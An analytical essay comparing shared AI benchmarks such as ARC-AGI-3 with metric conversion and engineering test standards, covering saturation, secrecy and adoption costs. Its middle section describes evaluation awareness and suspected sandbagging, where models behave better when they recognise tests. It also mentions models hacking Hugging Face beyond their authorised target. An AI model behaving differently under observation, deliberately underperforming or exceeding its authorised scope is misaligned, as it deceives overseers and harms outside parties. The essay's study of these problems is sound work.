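When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *R&D World*. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covered an analysis of 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent by July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup in September, and its successor reached 100 per cent in the adapted setup in November, eight months after the launch.

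The winning score in the annual competition for the older ARC-AGI-2 also rose, from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Scores on other tests are also at or near the maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench and 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems.

A test stops being useful for comparison when most entrants score near the top. GPT-6 Astra's six reasoning settings scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, but between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one, where the scores are almost no help in choosing between settings. The same test can therefore remain informative in one setup after it has stopped being so in another, which is a practical reason for ARC Prize to keep running the standard setup.

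ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. It will need new tasks, a new baseline and new runs of any older models people want to include, and a score of 30 per cent on it will have no fixed relation to any score on its predecessor. A longer ruler, by contrast, has the same millimetres as a shorter one. Caterpillar and GM could spend decades converting to metric because the millimetre would not change in the meantime. An AI developer that adopts a shared benchmark can expect to use it for some months before having to adopt another.

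### Models that recognise a test

A bolt can't detect that it is being tested, but AI models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI listed it as a limitation of the alignment tests in GPT-6 Astra's system card. Two months later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing the next system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

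This could make progress look better than it is. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 per cent. Its successor recognises 95 per cent of its tests and misbehaves 10 per cent of the time otherwise, so its measured rate is 0.5 per cent. The measured rate has halved, even though the new model misbehaves twice as often in ordinary use.

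Real models are probably less consistent than this. A model may mention that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, and evaluators can count only the signs they see. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests without writing that it had, which would make the counts too low. He also worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some biology tests slipped slightly, which could be due to modest sandbagging or ordinary variation, and evaluators cannot tell which from the scores alone.

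The problem is worse for a shared standard than for a private test. If every developer uses the same well-known scenarios, descriptions of them will spread through papers and news reports into training data, and models will recognise them more easily.

### Secret tests and outside harm

Teaching the metric system to millions of schoolchildren did not make it less useful, but evaluators have to keep at least part of an AI test hidden, or models will learn the answers. ARC Prize holds back a set of games for this reason. In the same setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. The public games may be easier, but outsiders cannot check because they can see only the public set.

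Developers also keep some information secret. ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that the adapted setup preserves, so it could measure the effect of preserving that reasoning but not see what it contained. Companies have commercial reasons to hide such material. A rival can train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation in the same release as GPT-6.2 Astra. A full record of a test would be the best evidence for an outside checker, but it would also be useful training material for a competitor.

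Unlike the size of a bolt, some AI evaluation results are dangerous to publish in detail. OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Announcing that judgement does little harm, but the working attacks behind it could help a criminal. Evaluators can publish the conclusion and withhold the evidence, but then everyone else has to trust them.

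Most of the cost of staying with inches fell on the firm that stayed, or on the customers, suppliers and mechanics who dealt with it. They could complain, charge more or go elsewhere. Inadequate AI testing can harm people who have no dealings with the developer. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test when OpenAI's models hacked it. OpenAI later built an evaluation based on the incident, in which an earlier model went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. A company deciding how much to test will tend to count its own losses and not those of outsiders like Hugging Face, so it will probably test too little, even if it is careful by its own standards.

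This is an argument for testing, and only indirectly for testing with common methods. Two developers using quite different evaluations could both have caught the problem. Common methods would help outsiders tell which of the two had tested thoroughly enough.

### What makes adoption easier

A shared evaluation standard has an advantage over metric conversion because few companies have to agree on it. In metric conversion, GM had more than 40,000 suppliers and the gasoline industry had over 170,000 stations. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, four competing AI companies, including most of the leading American developers, voluntarily reported ARC-AGI results in 2025. Britain's instant coffee makers showed that a few large producers can change together without a legal deadline. AI companies may still fear antitrust law, as the oil companies did, when they meet to agree on anything.

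Running one more automated benchmark is also cheap for a company of this size. A full run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,332 and $49,791, depending on the setup and the reasoning setting. All twelve combinations cost about $359,000, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the American state laws begin to apply in full. Tests that need volunteers, or experts to review what a model did, cost more, and they include many of the tests that matter for safety.

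A developer can also add a test without giving up the ones it has. A manufacturer that kept two systems had to keep two stocks of bolts for up to 50 years, while a developer only has to report another number. In the earlier example of a firm with ten partners, running both standards cost 5 in total, so it was worthwhile once three partners had adopted the new one. If it costs 0.5, one partner is enough, and a firm that goes first loses only 0.5 if nobody follows.

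A benchmark that costs little to adopt also costs little to drop. A developer can stop using one before its next release and save money, whereas Caterpillar had a reason to keep its metric drawings because undoing them would have been expensive.

The incentive to adopt also differs. A supplier gains sales by matching its customers' units, because a metric bolt is useless to a customer whose nuts are in inches. But an AI model works equally well whatever tests its rivals use. When a developer reports the same test as its competitors, most of the benefit goes to customers, researchers and officials who want to compare models, and the developer expects to gain only if it thinks its own will compare well. Few partners and low costs make adoption easy for a willing company but give a reluctant one little reason to start.

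### The comparison with engineering standards

A defender of the metric precedent could reply that units are the wrong comparison. An evaluation is a test method, and the 1975 Act counted test methods as engineering standards. Several of the differences above look much less unusual when evaluations are compared with the tests engineers already use.

Unlike feet and meters, AI evaluations have no formula for converting between their results. Hardness tests for metals have the same limitation. The Rockwell, Brinell and Vickers methods press a ball or a point into the metal, but they use different shapes and loads, and no exact formula connects their results. Engineers still make good use of hardness by relying on conversion tables compiled from experiments, each valid only for certain metals. Evaluators could compile similar tables for benchmarks, although GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that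 a table for converting between setups might fail even within one model.

A badly made boiler or car can injure a passer-by, so harm to outsiders is not unique to AI. People also argue about what makes a car safe, and carmakers design with the known crash tests in mind. In these ways, an AI evaluation is more like a crash test than a standard bolt size or a unit such as the inch.

Some products recognised tests before AI models did. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. But people had written that software on purpose, so investigators could find it and hold the company responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there may be no particular piece of code to find. The remedy is similar in both cases, which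 is to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in use. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever outside customers have it use software tools, but according to its system card, the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

The reply is less effective against the objection about speed of change. A method for testing the strength of steel can serve for decades, long enough for a committee to write it down and for firms to recover the cost of adopting it. The European standards bodies are more than a year and a half past their original deadline for AI standards, and ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly unsolved to solved in less than half that time. A standard that named particular benchmarks could be out of date by the time it was published. A standard for how to choose, run and report benchmarks would last longer, but it would leave each developer more freedom over the questions.

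An AI evaluation also differs in its need for secrecy. Manufacturers must read a bolt standard to meet it, so standards bodies want everyone to have the document. A benchmark becomes less useful as more people and models see its questions. Evaluators can hide some of the questions, as MLCommons does, but developers, unlike bolt makers, must then accept a grade on a test they cannot fully inspect.
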